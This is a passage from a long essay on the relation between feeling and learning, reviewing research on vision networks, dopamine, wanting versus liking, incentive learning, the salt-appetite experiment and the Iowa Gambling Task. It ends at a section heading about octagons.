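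A network without feelings can still help predict how people will respond emotionally to an image. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* with 180 vision networks that had learned only standard visual tasks. People had rated images of objects, faces, landscapes and art for pleasantness, arousal (how stirring an image is) and beauty. Without changing the networks, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of their internal activity to the ratings. The predictions accounted for more than half of the explainable variance in the average ratings of each kind. Explainable variance is the part of the differences between images that a perfect model could predict, given the noise in people's ratings.

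On this account, the networks do not feel anything or prefer one image to another. The human ratings determined which weighted sum of the networks' activity counts as pleasant, and without them nothing in that activity would have marked one image as more pleasant than another. But the networks had learned, without affect, the visual distinctions on which people's feelings largely depend. This counts against the strong selection claim, because these are the distinctions we would most expect a learner to need feelings to discover.

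However, the figures concern average ratings, and averaging removes much of what James meant by interest. A model can predict the average reaction to a postmark without explaining why a stamp collector reacts differently.

### Curiosity, chosen photographs and the training loss

The unrewarded rats may have been rewarded by the pleasure of exploring. Unlike a hidden relief at leaving the maze, this pleasure passes Meehl's test, because animals will work for the chance to explore in other situations. In the 1950s Montgomery taught rats to choose the arm of a maze that led to a larger maze they could explore, and Butler taught monkeys to open the correct door for a look at the room outside. Latent learning therefore does not show that a creature with no interests would learn.

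But this reply supports only a weaker version of the selection claim. James needed interests that differ between species and individuals. General curiosity draws an animal to anything unfamiliar, so its attention depends more on the layout of the maze than on its needs. Curiosity can explain why Seward's rats explored both arms, but which box they learned to associate with each arm depended on how the maze was built. Curiosity also cannot explain DINO's learning, because DINO had none, although engineers have built versions of curiosity into other programs.

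A better objection to the network evidence is that human interests affected both what the network saw and which differences it learned to ignore. Photographers point their cameras at things they care about and usually put them near the middle of the picture. DINO's designers also trained it to give matching outputs for differently coloured versions of a photograph, which suits someone who wants to recognise a car whatever its paint, but not someone who wants to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

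Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on video from cameras worn on young children's heads, so no photographer chose what to show. Many objects were blurred or half-visible, but the networks still learned enough for a simple classifier to recognise many everyday things. The children's interests still influenced the video, because children turn their heads towards what they like. A defender of James can reasonably argue that much of an animal's selection happens in this way, before learning starts, when it decides where to go and what to look at. But that defender must also admit that the learning itself can happen without any interest of the learner's own. James denied that this was true of his dogs, even though they could hardly avoid seeing the statues.

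The last reply is that a network does have a goal, which is to reduce its training loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from what the training procedure requires. This is partly right, because training reaches a low loss from many different random starting points and so is goal-like in the same minimal sense as a thermostat. Learning also seems to need some standard for ranking one change above another. As with James's polyp, though, that supports the dependence claim more than the selection claim.

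Unlike hunger, a training loss also has no connection with a bodily need. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* contrasts a network trained to recognise predators, whose training objective includes usefulness to the animal, with a self-supervised one, where the purpose of the learning is much less obvious. It suggests that self-supervised learning produces a general-purpose visual system. If that is right, a mouse's needs may explain why mice evolved such a system, but they do not explain why a particular mouse learned to tell one leaf pattern from another.

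## Pleasure, wanting and the brain's learning signal

Interfering with a rat's dopamine cells makes it worse at learning that one neutral cue follows another. This is hard to explain if dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical, as most neuroscientists thought in the 1980s, because a tone followed by a light gives a rat little pleasure. Part of the confusion arises because "valence" covers at least three processes. An animal can like a reward, meaning that it gets pleasure from it. It can want the reward, meaning that it feels drawn to it or will work for it. Its brain can also use the reward to correct its predictions. These processes usually occur together, so researchers took decades to separate them.

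### Rats that worked for an electric current

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, aimed an electrode at a part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, and missed. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes his account of what followed. Olds gave the rat's brain a mild shock whenever it entered one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back. At first he thought the current made it curious. The next day he found that he could steer the rat almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and the current available halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food.

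Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that a rat that could stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever did so about once every five seconds. With electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus, the rate reached 2,000 presses an hour. Some critics suggested that the current forced the movement, as a seizure would. Olds replied by showing that rats learned mazes to get the current much as hungry rats learn them to get food.

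*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) noted that the pathways of the dopamine cells are among the best places to put the electrode. Cocaine and amphetamine also prolong dopamine's effects, so it was natural to conclude that dopamine is pleasure. Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". The neuroscientist Roy Wise later proposed that the brain turns dopamine signals into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'" (quoted in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*).

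But the rats had shown only that they would work for the current. Olds reported that when he switched it off, a rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep, and that a single free shock was enough to start it pressing again. An animal that remembered a great pleasure might have tried for longer. This rat behaved more as if each shock made it want another, although it may just have learned quickly that the lever no longer worked.

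### The prediction error

Schultz had recorded from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired less than usual exactly when the juice was due.

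Schultz and colleagues recognised this pattern from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had brought into psychology in the early 1980s. The method estimates the value V of each moment, with later rewards counting for less, and compares each estimate with what happens next:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the prediction error, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now), which raises the estimate if it was too low and lowers it if it was too high.

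Suppose that a light comes on and goes off, and that one unit of juice arrives after a wait. Let γ be 0.9, and let the learner correct its estimates by half of each error. The light and the wait both start with a value of zero. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero throughout. The prediction errors are then:

| Trial | Light comes on | Light goes off | Juice is due |
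|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice then withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The learner adds half of this error to the value of the wait, which becomes 0.5. On the second trial, when the light goes off, the learner enters the wait, which now has some value, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The learner adds half of that error to the value of the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial the light itself produces a small error when it comes on. After many trials the wait is worth 1 and the light 0.9, and only the arrival of the light still produces an error. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the dip in the monkeys'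 cells.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is pleasure. A trained monkey still drinks the juice and presumably still enjoys it, but the dopamine cells that initially fired in response to the juice no longer do.

The cells also responded similarly to juice and to a piece of apple. A signal like this has a size and a sign but does not distinguish between kinds of reward, so a similar signal for harm could not by itself explain which cue Garcia's rats learned to avoid.

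### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed that dopamine was pleasure until his own experiments changed his mind. He measured how much rats liked a taste by putting a solution directly into their mouths and filming their faces. Rats typically lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains why this is a better test of liking than how much a rat eats. A rat has to approach food and choose to eat it, so the amount it eats depends on wanting as well as liking. In the taste test, the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution.

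Destroying a rat's dopamine pathways with a toxin, or blocking its dopamine receptors with drugs, reduces its motivation to eat but does not seem to change its facial reactions to tastes. Raising dopamine increases motivation. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes rats that run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, without reliable changes in the facial reactions that indicate liking. Liking seems to depend more on other chemicals. According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens, one of the main regions that dopamine cells signal to, increases the number of positive facial reactions.

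*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cites studies in which drugs that block dopamine receptors, or diets that reduce dopamine release, lowered how much people said they wanted food, cocaine or heroin but did not change their ratings of how pleasurable it was.

Berridge and Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction. Repeated use of some drugs can make the dopamine system respond more strongly to them for a long time, a change called sensitisation. If dopamine produces wanting, sensitisation should strengthen the craving without increasing the enjoyment, and an addict may crave a drug that he hardly likes any more. If dopamine caused pleasure instead, a sensitised user would enjoy the drug more and could take less of it for the same effect. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that nobody thinks addiction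 works this way.

Wanting in this sense differs from having a represented goal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson use "wanting" in quotation marks for a cue-triggered urge, and without them for an ordinary desire for something a person could name. The urge depends on the cue's past association with reward and on the brain's current state. A bodily need can change it very quickly, as when a rat short of salt approaches a cue for brine, which it has always disliked. An addict can therefore have the represented goal of giving up a drug and still feel a strong urge to take it.

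Some evidence separates wanting from liking less clearly. Rats drinking from a spout lick in bursts, and the bursts get shorter if the experimenter dilutes the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that raclopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, shortens them similarly, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. Defenders of the distinction reply that drinking from a spout is voluntary, so the drug may have reduced wanting. The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on facial reactions as the measure of liking. Those reactions may not show felt pleasure either, since rats without a forebrain also make them.

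### Learning in mice without dopamine

*Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes mice that Zhou and Palmiter engineered to be unable to make dopamine. The mice seem normal at birth, but they gradually move and eat less and die at about three weeks. L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, can save them. Restoring dopamine to a tenth of its normal level in the striatum, a region involved in choosing and starting actions, is enough for them to feed normally.

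*Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* treats these mice as the main evidence that learning from reward needs dopamine. On this reading, the mice keep the reflexes for eating but starve because they never learn to look for food. But mice that knew where to find food would also starve if they had no urge to go there.

*Dopamine in the Brain* describes how Siobhan Robinson and her colleagues distinguished these explanations. They gave caffeine to mice without dopamine, which made the mice active without relying on dopamine, and trained them to find food in a T-shaped maze. On a later day they gave the mice L-dopa, and the mice's behaviour showed that they had already learned where the food was. Like the rats that had explored Tolman's empty maze, they had learned more than their earlier behaviour showed. Robinson's team concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or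 learn about them.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine does help with some kinds of learning. Dopamine cells need NMDA receptors to fire in normal bursts. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that mice whose dopamine cells lack these receptors are worse at learning mazes and at learning to act for a reward, and that poor performance does not explain the deficits. *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* also found slower learning of actions. But the mice still learned to approach a cue for food, or the place where the food would arrive. This result is also a problem for Berridge and Robinson's theory, which implies that dopamine makes such cues attractive.

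Without dopamine, animals seem to learn some things about reward but learn others less well. On Robinson's account, these mice still liked the food, so they do not show that learning is possible without valence.

### The dispute over what dopamine encodes

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenged the standard account of dopamine, which is that it signals a prediction error. On the standard account, an animal learns how much reward to expect after each cue. Jeong and colleagues proposed that the animal instead works backwards from a reward, searching its memory for what came before and learning about cues that have preceded rewards more often than chance would explain. On their account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

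Forward and backward learning can give very different results. Suppose a tone sounds a hundred times, sugar follows it five times, and sugar never comes without the tone. The tone is a poor sign that sugar is coming, since sugar follows it only 5 per cent of the time. But an animal that looks back from the sugar will find that the tone came first every time.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two accounts make different predictions. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The first drops were the least expected, so on the standard account they should have produced the largest dopamine response. Instead, the response grew with experience, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, mice learned that sugar followed a sound and then stopped getting the sugar. They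 eventually stopped licking when they heard the sound, but the sound still triggered dopamine release. Under a simple prediction-error model, that release should have disappeared too.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment that favours the prediction error. Their mice learned that water followed odour A three times out of four. The experimenters then gave some mice extra water without warning and gave others the same amount after a new odour, C. Odour A now came before only half of the rewards in both groups, so if mice learn by looking back from each reward to what preceded it, both groups should have learned the same thing about A. But only the mice that got unannounced water licked less when they smelled A, and their dopamine response to A fell more than the other group's.

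The formula can explain this if the mice also learn a value for the time between trials. When water arrives unannounced, that time becomes more valuable, so V(now) is higher when odour A appears, and the error is smaller. When odour C announces the extra water, a mouse has less reason to expect water before it smells C. The explanation depends on how the mouse divides up its experience. A model that could time the whole task perfectly predicted a fall in both groups, which was wrong. Qian and colleagues found a division that matched the results, and a neural network trained with prediction errors developed a similar one. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, had already argued that a single chain of moments is too simple and that the brain makes several strands of prediction at once.

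A commentary on the experiment, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), presents it as confirming the standard account. But the experiment also creates a difficulty for the view that valence comes before all cognition, because a brain cannot calculate this error until it has some way of telling one situation from another. The errors may then change which situations the brain distinguishes, as they did in the network, so neither process has to be complete before the other starts.

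Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) still defend their account in a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They suggest that Qian's mice treated odours A and C as similar because both led to water, and that this protected what the mice had learned about A. They also report a new experiment in which mice learned that two tones were each followed by sugar half the time. Some mice then heard only the first tone, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response to it. Others heard it without sugar but kept getting sugar after the second tone. Later, after a period without any sugar, both tones led to sugar again. The first group relearned the first tone within a few trials, so they had not forgotten it. The second group took as long as they had originally, and 40 per cent of them never relearned it.

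The backward account explains this because a memory of what comes before sugar can change only when sugar arrives, so the link between the first tone and sugar weakened each time the second group got sugar without hearing that tone. When the researchers suppressed the dopamine cells during those rewards, the mice kept the memory. Several prediction-error models failed to reproduce the results. But the backward account fits Qian's results only with the added assumption about similar odours, much as the standard account needs the task to be divided in the right way.

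Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone led to sugar, with trials about one minute apart for some mice and ten minutes apart for others. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so both took roughly the same total time. This is a further problem for ordinary prediction-error models, which treat the speed of learning as an adjustable number and do not explain why it should rise in proportion to the time between trials. The backward account predicts this. The result also counts against Spencer's law of repetition, since mice given ten times as many pairings in the same time did not learn more.

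### Why evidence about one process does not settle the others

Both sides in this dispute think that dopamine guides learning, and neither side's account requires its release to feel pleasant. Dopamine may also guide learning about things other than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats during sensory preconditioning. The release tracked errors in predicting both neutral cues and reward. This would explain why interfering with dopamine weakens rats' learning even when there is no reward.

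Dopamine can still affect both learning and wanting. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that brief dopamine signals both teach an animal about a cue and help produce its response to that cue. If so, a drug that blocks dopamine could make a rat slower to reach food even when it has fully learned where the food is.

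The selection claim could therefore be true of the learning signal but not of pleasure. A small part of the brain may be enough to calculate the prediction error. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an October 2025 preprint in which Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard traced the prediction error in mice to a circuit of two types of cell. This finding does not establish whether the mice feel anything when the circuit is active.

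Most of the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately comes from drugs, brain damage or addiction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats these cases as exceptions to the normal one, in which animals want what they find rewarding. A healthy rat that runs eagerly to a sweet drink probably likes it. But its eagerness is poor evidence of pleasure if an experimenter has just raised its dopamine, and we could not infer from its pleasure what it had learned about the route.

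## How an outcome becomes a goal

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. The rat may press because it represents the pellet and knows that pressing brings it, or the sight of the lever may just trigger a practised movement that the prediction errors of earlier meals have strengthened. The rat has a represented goal only in the first case, but it behaves the same way in both as long as the pellets keep coming. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine designed experiments to tell the two cases apart, and then asked how hunger turns food into a goal.

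### Two tests

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. Each part has its own test.

The first test breaks the causal link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure, called contingency degradation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then starts delivering the same food whether or not the rat presses. If a pellet becomes as likely in a second without a press as in a second with one, pressing no longer affects whether food arrives. Rats then press less, even though the food is as good as ever and pellets still sometimes follow presses.

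The second test, outcome devaluation, changes the value of the food and leaves the causal link alone. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* sets out a typical version:

1. In separate sessions, a rat learns that one lever gives food pellets and another gives sugar solution.
2. The experimenter lets the rat have as much as it likes of one of them, say the pellets.
3. The rat gets both levers together for the first time, and neither lever delivers anything.

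The rat usually presses the sugar lever more. General fullness doesn't explain this, since it would reduce pressing on both levers. The levers must deliver no food during the test, because a rat that earned an unwanted pellet could learn by trial and error to stop pressing. Without food, the rat has to combine what it knows about each lever with how much it wants each food now. The traveller to Lisbon does something similar when she changes her ticket before setting off.

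A habit fails this test because it links the lever to pressing and contains no information about the food. In a simple temporal-difference learner, the stored value of pressing changes only through prediction errors that occur when the learner presses. Eating pellets in another cage doesn't change that value, so the rat keeps pressing for food it doesn't want. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports this insensitivity in rats after long training on a schedule that made food available at unpredictable intervals.

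A rat that fails the test may not be acting from habit. Iguchi's rats were also insensitive to devaluation at the very start of training, when they readily pressed unfamiliar levers too and could hardly have formed an ingrained habit. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) suggests that with long training, an animal's representation of a particular food may blur into something like "tasty food". The rat could then still be working towards an outcome it represents, even after the particular food has lost its value.

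### Why a hungry rat may not work harder for food

*Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hunger did not directly raise the value of food. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for protein-rich pellets or a starchy solution, both new to them. Balleine then made some of the rats hungry and tested them without food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Another group, which had eaten one of the new foods while hungry before the test, did adjust their pressing.

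The same thing happens in the other direction. Burton and Balleine (2022) write in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that rats that have learned to press while hungry do not press less when full until they have eaten the food in that state. This is consistent with the devaluation test, because a rat that eats pellets until it wants no more has learned what they are worth on a full stomach.

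Burton and Balleine also describe an experiment in which hungry rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Researchers have found the same need for direct experience in studies of warmth, sexual rewards and drugs. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, which means learning how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state.

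Incentive learning may help explain some of the conflicting results from older maze experiments, where experimenters changed a rat's need between training and testing. Dayan and Berridge describe rats that had learned a maze while thirsty and kept going to the water when they were suddenly hungry. Once they had tasted the food while hungry, they went to it instead. A rat that ignores the food arm may therefore know where the food is but not yet have learned that it is worth having when hungry.

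### Feeling as the link between body and plan

Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, explain incentive learning with a story about Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. He was thirsty, found a market in Palermo and ate his first watermelon, which was delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty again and walked back to the market for more, but the watermelon now disgusted him. His body had associated the new taste with the sickness, but he had planned the walk using the value watermelon had for him before he was sick.

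Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, and the experimenters then made them mildly ill with an injection. When the rats next had the lever, which no longer delivered sugar water, they pressed it as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group had the same training and illness but tasted the sugar water again in a different cage before the test, and these rats did not press the lever.

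Dickinson and Balleine conclude that two systems in the rat value the same drink differently. One is a set of bodily reactions to things like poison and thirst. The other plans actions using beliefs about cause and effect, and has no direct access to the first. The illness changed the bodily reaction at once, but the planning system kept the old value until the rat tasted the sugar water and felt sick. Their hedonic interface theory holds that feelings exist to connect the two systems. When the animal perceives the drink and feels nausea at the same time, the planning system gives the drink a lower value.

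The experiments support the claim that the planning system needs contact with the outcome, but they don't establish that a *feeling* passes on the value. Tasting the drink also makes a rat gape and triggers signals in its gut and brainstem, any of which might update the value without the rat feeling anything. In 1995 Balleine, Garner and Dickinson reported that ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, reduces how much rats devalue a food that was followed by illness. This is good evidence that the nausea response matters, but it cannot show that the rats felt nausea, because a drug that blocks a feeling also blocks the signals that would cause it.

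The philosopher Patrick Butlin developed the argument in *Affective Experience and Evidence for Animal Consciousness* (2020). He regards these experiments as better evidence of feeling in rats than some well-known studies of animal pain. A rat that pulls its foot away from something hot may be acting only on reflex. Dickinson and Balleine's rats have two evaluations of the same drink but can use only one of them to choose actions. Butlin thinks this is what a difference between an unconscious and a conscious evaluation would look like. A sceptic can accept the contrast but describe it as a difference between information that is available to the planning system and information that is not. Computers contain many such differences, and nobody takes them as evidence of feeling. Campero's *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists the hedonic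 interface among thirteen proposed signs of felt pleasure or pain, but treats none of them as proof.

Incentive learning supports part of the old claim that affect comes first, whether or not the rat feels the signal. A rat can represent a food and know how to get it, yet not work harder for it when hungry until eating it in that state has affected the animal. But the rat first learns that its action produces the food, and the new value then attaches to an outcome it already represents.

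### The salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats needed no such taste. Twelve rats had tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

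After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory rats do not normally run short of salt, so the state was new to them. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it, grasped it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active. The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they licked their lips at it. Several days later, once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction.

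A stored value cannot explain this, because every experience the rats had had of the salt was bad. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the body's current state adjusts what the rat has learned:

value of the cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the outcome, κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain, and γV(next) is the discounted value of what comes afterwards. κ is 1 in the state in which the rat learned, so log κ is zero and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 for the salt and nothing follows it. If salt shortage raises κ to 50, the natural logarithm is about 3.9 and the cue's value rises from −2 to about 1.9.

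Berridge helped devise this formula, but he and Dayan say that it describes the change without explaining how the brain makes it. To raise the value of the salt lever but not that of the sugar lever, the brain has to know which lever goes with salt. A stored value cannot contain that information, because it records only how bad the outcome was, not how it tasted. The rats must therefore have represented the saltiness of the liquid separately from its unpleasantness.

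These rats learned that the lever meant salt before they had the need that made salt attractive. That is a problem for anyone who thinks a creature must have a goal before it can represent anything. It is less of a problem for the claim that valence steers learning, because the rats hated the salt from the start and so had good reason to learn what predicted it. The rats also did not have to learn from the salt shortage that salt was good for them, because evolution seems to have built in that connection, much as James thought it built in a dog's interest in smells.

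### Attraction to a cue and choice of an action

The salt experiment seems to contradict incentive learning, since Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to taste an outcome in their new state and Robinson and Berridge's rats did not. The results may differ because the rats learned in different ways. Dickinson and Balleine's rats learned that pressing produced food, which psychologists call instrumental learning. Robinson and Berridge's rats got salt whatever they did, and had learned only that one event predicts another. This is called Pavlovian learning, after Pavlov, who taught dogs to salivate at a signal.

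Pavlovian responses seem to depend directly on the body's current state. A salt-starved rat gnaws the lever because the lever has become attractive in itself, even though gnawing it has never produced salt. This is the cue-triggered "wanting" that Berridge distinguishes from an ordinary desire. It uses a representation of salt, but the rat isn't carrying out a plan to get some. A plan needs a value for its outcome, and the rat apparently relies on experience for that value.

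Drugs that block dopamine receptors provide independent evidence for this division. Dayan and Berridge report that these drugs reduce the attraction of Pavlovian cues but leave incentive learning intact. Some older experiments seem to conflict with the division, because salt-starved rats immediately pressed more on a lever that used to give them salt, before they had tasted salt in that state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites results of this sort. Robinson and Berridge reply that such a lever is also a cue for salt, so the rats may have been attracted to the lever itself. That is plausible, but a theorist could explain almost any sudden change in lever pressing this way, so the division needs independent support such as the dopamine evidence.

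Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a different explanation in 2005, in which the planning system can work out the food's new value straight away, but its estimate is uncertain because the state is new. Habits then control the rat's behaviour until a taste removes the uncertainty. Predicting what follows a cue may involve less uncertainty than predicting what an action will cause, which would explain why the salt rats responded immediately. Dayan and Berridge consider the matter open. Burton and Balleine's claim that hunger affects habits directly is a difficulty for this account, because if habits had controlled Balleine's hungry rats, the rats should have pressed more from the beginning.

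The salt experiment also complicates the idea that an outcome can give pleasure only through contact. More than 80 per cent of the rats licked their lips or paws when the salt lever appeared, before any salt had reached their mouths. If this reaction reflects felt pleasure, hedonic interface theory can accommodate it, because Dickinson and Balleine allow the thought of an outcome to substitute for its taste. But the theory would then have to explain why a hungry rat at a lever cannot revalue food by thinking about it.

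### A man who knew what would happen

People can revalue an outcome after being told that it is worth less. In a version of the devaluation test described in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, volunteers tilt a vending machine left or right to obtain two different outcomes. The experimenters then tell them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and most people switch to the other without first trying the devalued one. But they already care about credits, so they only learn how to get more of something they value. To find out what knowledge does without affect, we would need to study somebody who understood the consequences of his choices but had lost most of his feelings about them.

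The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought he had found such a person in the patient he calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a successful businessman, husband and father. Surgeons removed a brain tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes, mostly in the lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Afterwards his intelligence, memory and language were good, but he could no longer manage his life. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort some documents by date or by size. He lost his job, went bankrupt after putting his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, and was divorced twice.

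In the laboratory, Elliot could think of many ways to handle a difficult social situation and predict what each would lead to. After one such session, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. He also told Damasio that he no longer reacted to subjects that had once moved him strongly. Damasio concluded that without feelings, no option seemed better or worse to Elliot than any other, so he had no good way to choose.

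*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) offers a theory that fits this case. It defines a goal as a representation that links an outcome with affective meaning, the signs of progress towards it, and a plan of action. In this theory, lower and middle parts of the prefrontal cortex represent outcomes that matter to us, and its outer parts maintain plans and strategies. Damage like Elliot's would then leave a person with plenty of plans but little ability to choose an outcome to pursue. But somebody who puts his savings into a business wants something from it, so Elliot's case fits badly chosen goals better than an absence of goals.

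### The Iowa Gambling Task

A single life story can be explained in too many ways, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game, which they published in 1994. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws a hundred cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be. Every card wins money, and some also lose money.

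| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players come to prefer decks C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage go on drawing mostly from A and B.

In 1997 the Iowa group tested ten healthy people and six patients while measuring how much their palms sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. The researchers paused the game after twenty cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks. Most reported a hunch about those decks only around card 50, and by card 80 seven of the ten could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never sweated in advance. Three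 worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them. The researchers concluded that bodily reactions guide good decisions before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those reactions.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first conclusion in 2004. They suspected that the Iowa group's broad questions had missed much of what players knew. They asked healthy players to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay on average, and say which one they would pick if they had to stay with it. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to explain their choices. They identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their draws. The game therefore gives little reason to think that players can feel which decks are better before they know anything about them.

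Maia and McClelland did not test patients, so their results do not explain why the three patients who knew which decks were bad chose them anyway. But the results make those choices less surprising, because healthy players also sometimes drew from decks they had rated as worse. The patients' choices can also be explained without missing feelings. The first cards in the bad decks bring large wins and no losses, so players come to prefer these decks and then have to give up that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble reversing a first impression.

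Elliot's case remains the better evidence that someone can know the likely results of his actions and still choose badly. He lost much of his ability to decide but kept his knowledge of the world, which counts against the idea that having knowledge requires continued feeling. But he had gained that knowledge during three decades of normal emotion, so his case cannot show whether he could have acquired it without emotion.

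In 1999 the Iowa group described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Like Elliot, both had normal intelligence but made disastrous decisions. They also reasoned badly about social and moral problems, which Elliot did not. Perhaps a child who doesn't mind disapproval learns less about what other people disapprove of, as the weak form of the selection claim would predict. But this evidence comes from only two patients, and early brain damage can interfere with learning in ways unrelated to feeling.

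## Whether things are liked before they are recognised

The claim that we evaluate a thing before we recognise it concerns a fraction of a second, whereas damage like Elliot's affects what people choose and learn over years. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, believed that when something enters consciousness, we notice a feeling about it before we perceive what it is. *Feeling and Thinking* (Zajonc, 1980) revived this idea in opposition to the prevailing theory that a person first identifies an object's features, then weighs them, and only then likes or dislikes it.

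### Octagons shown for a thousandth of a second

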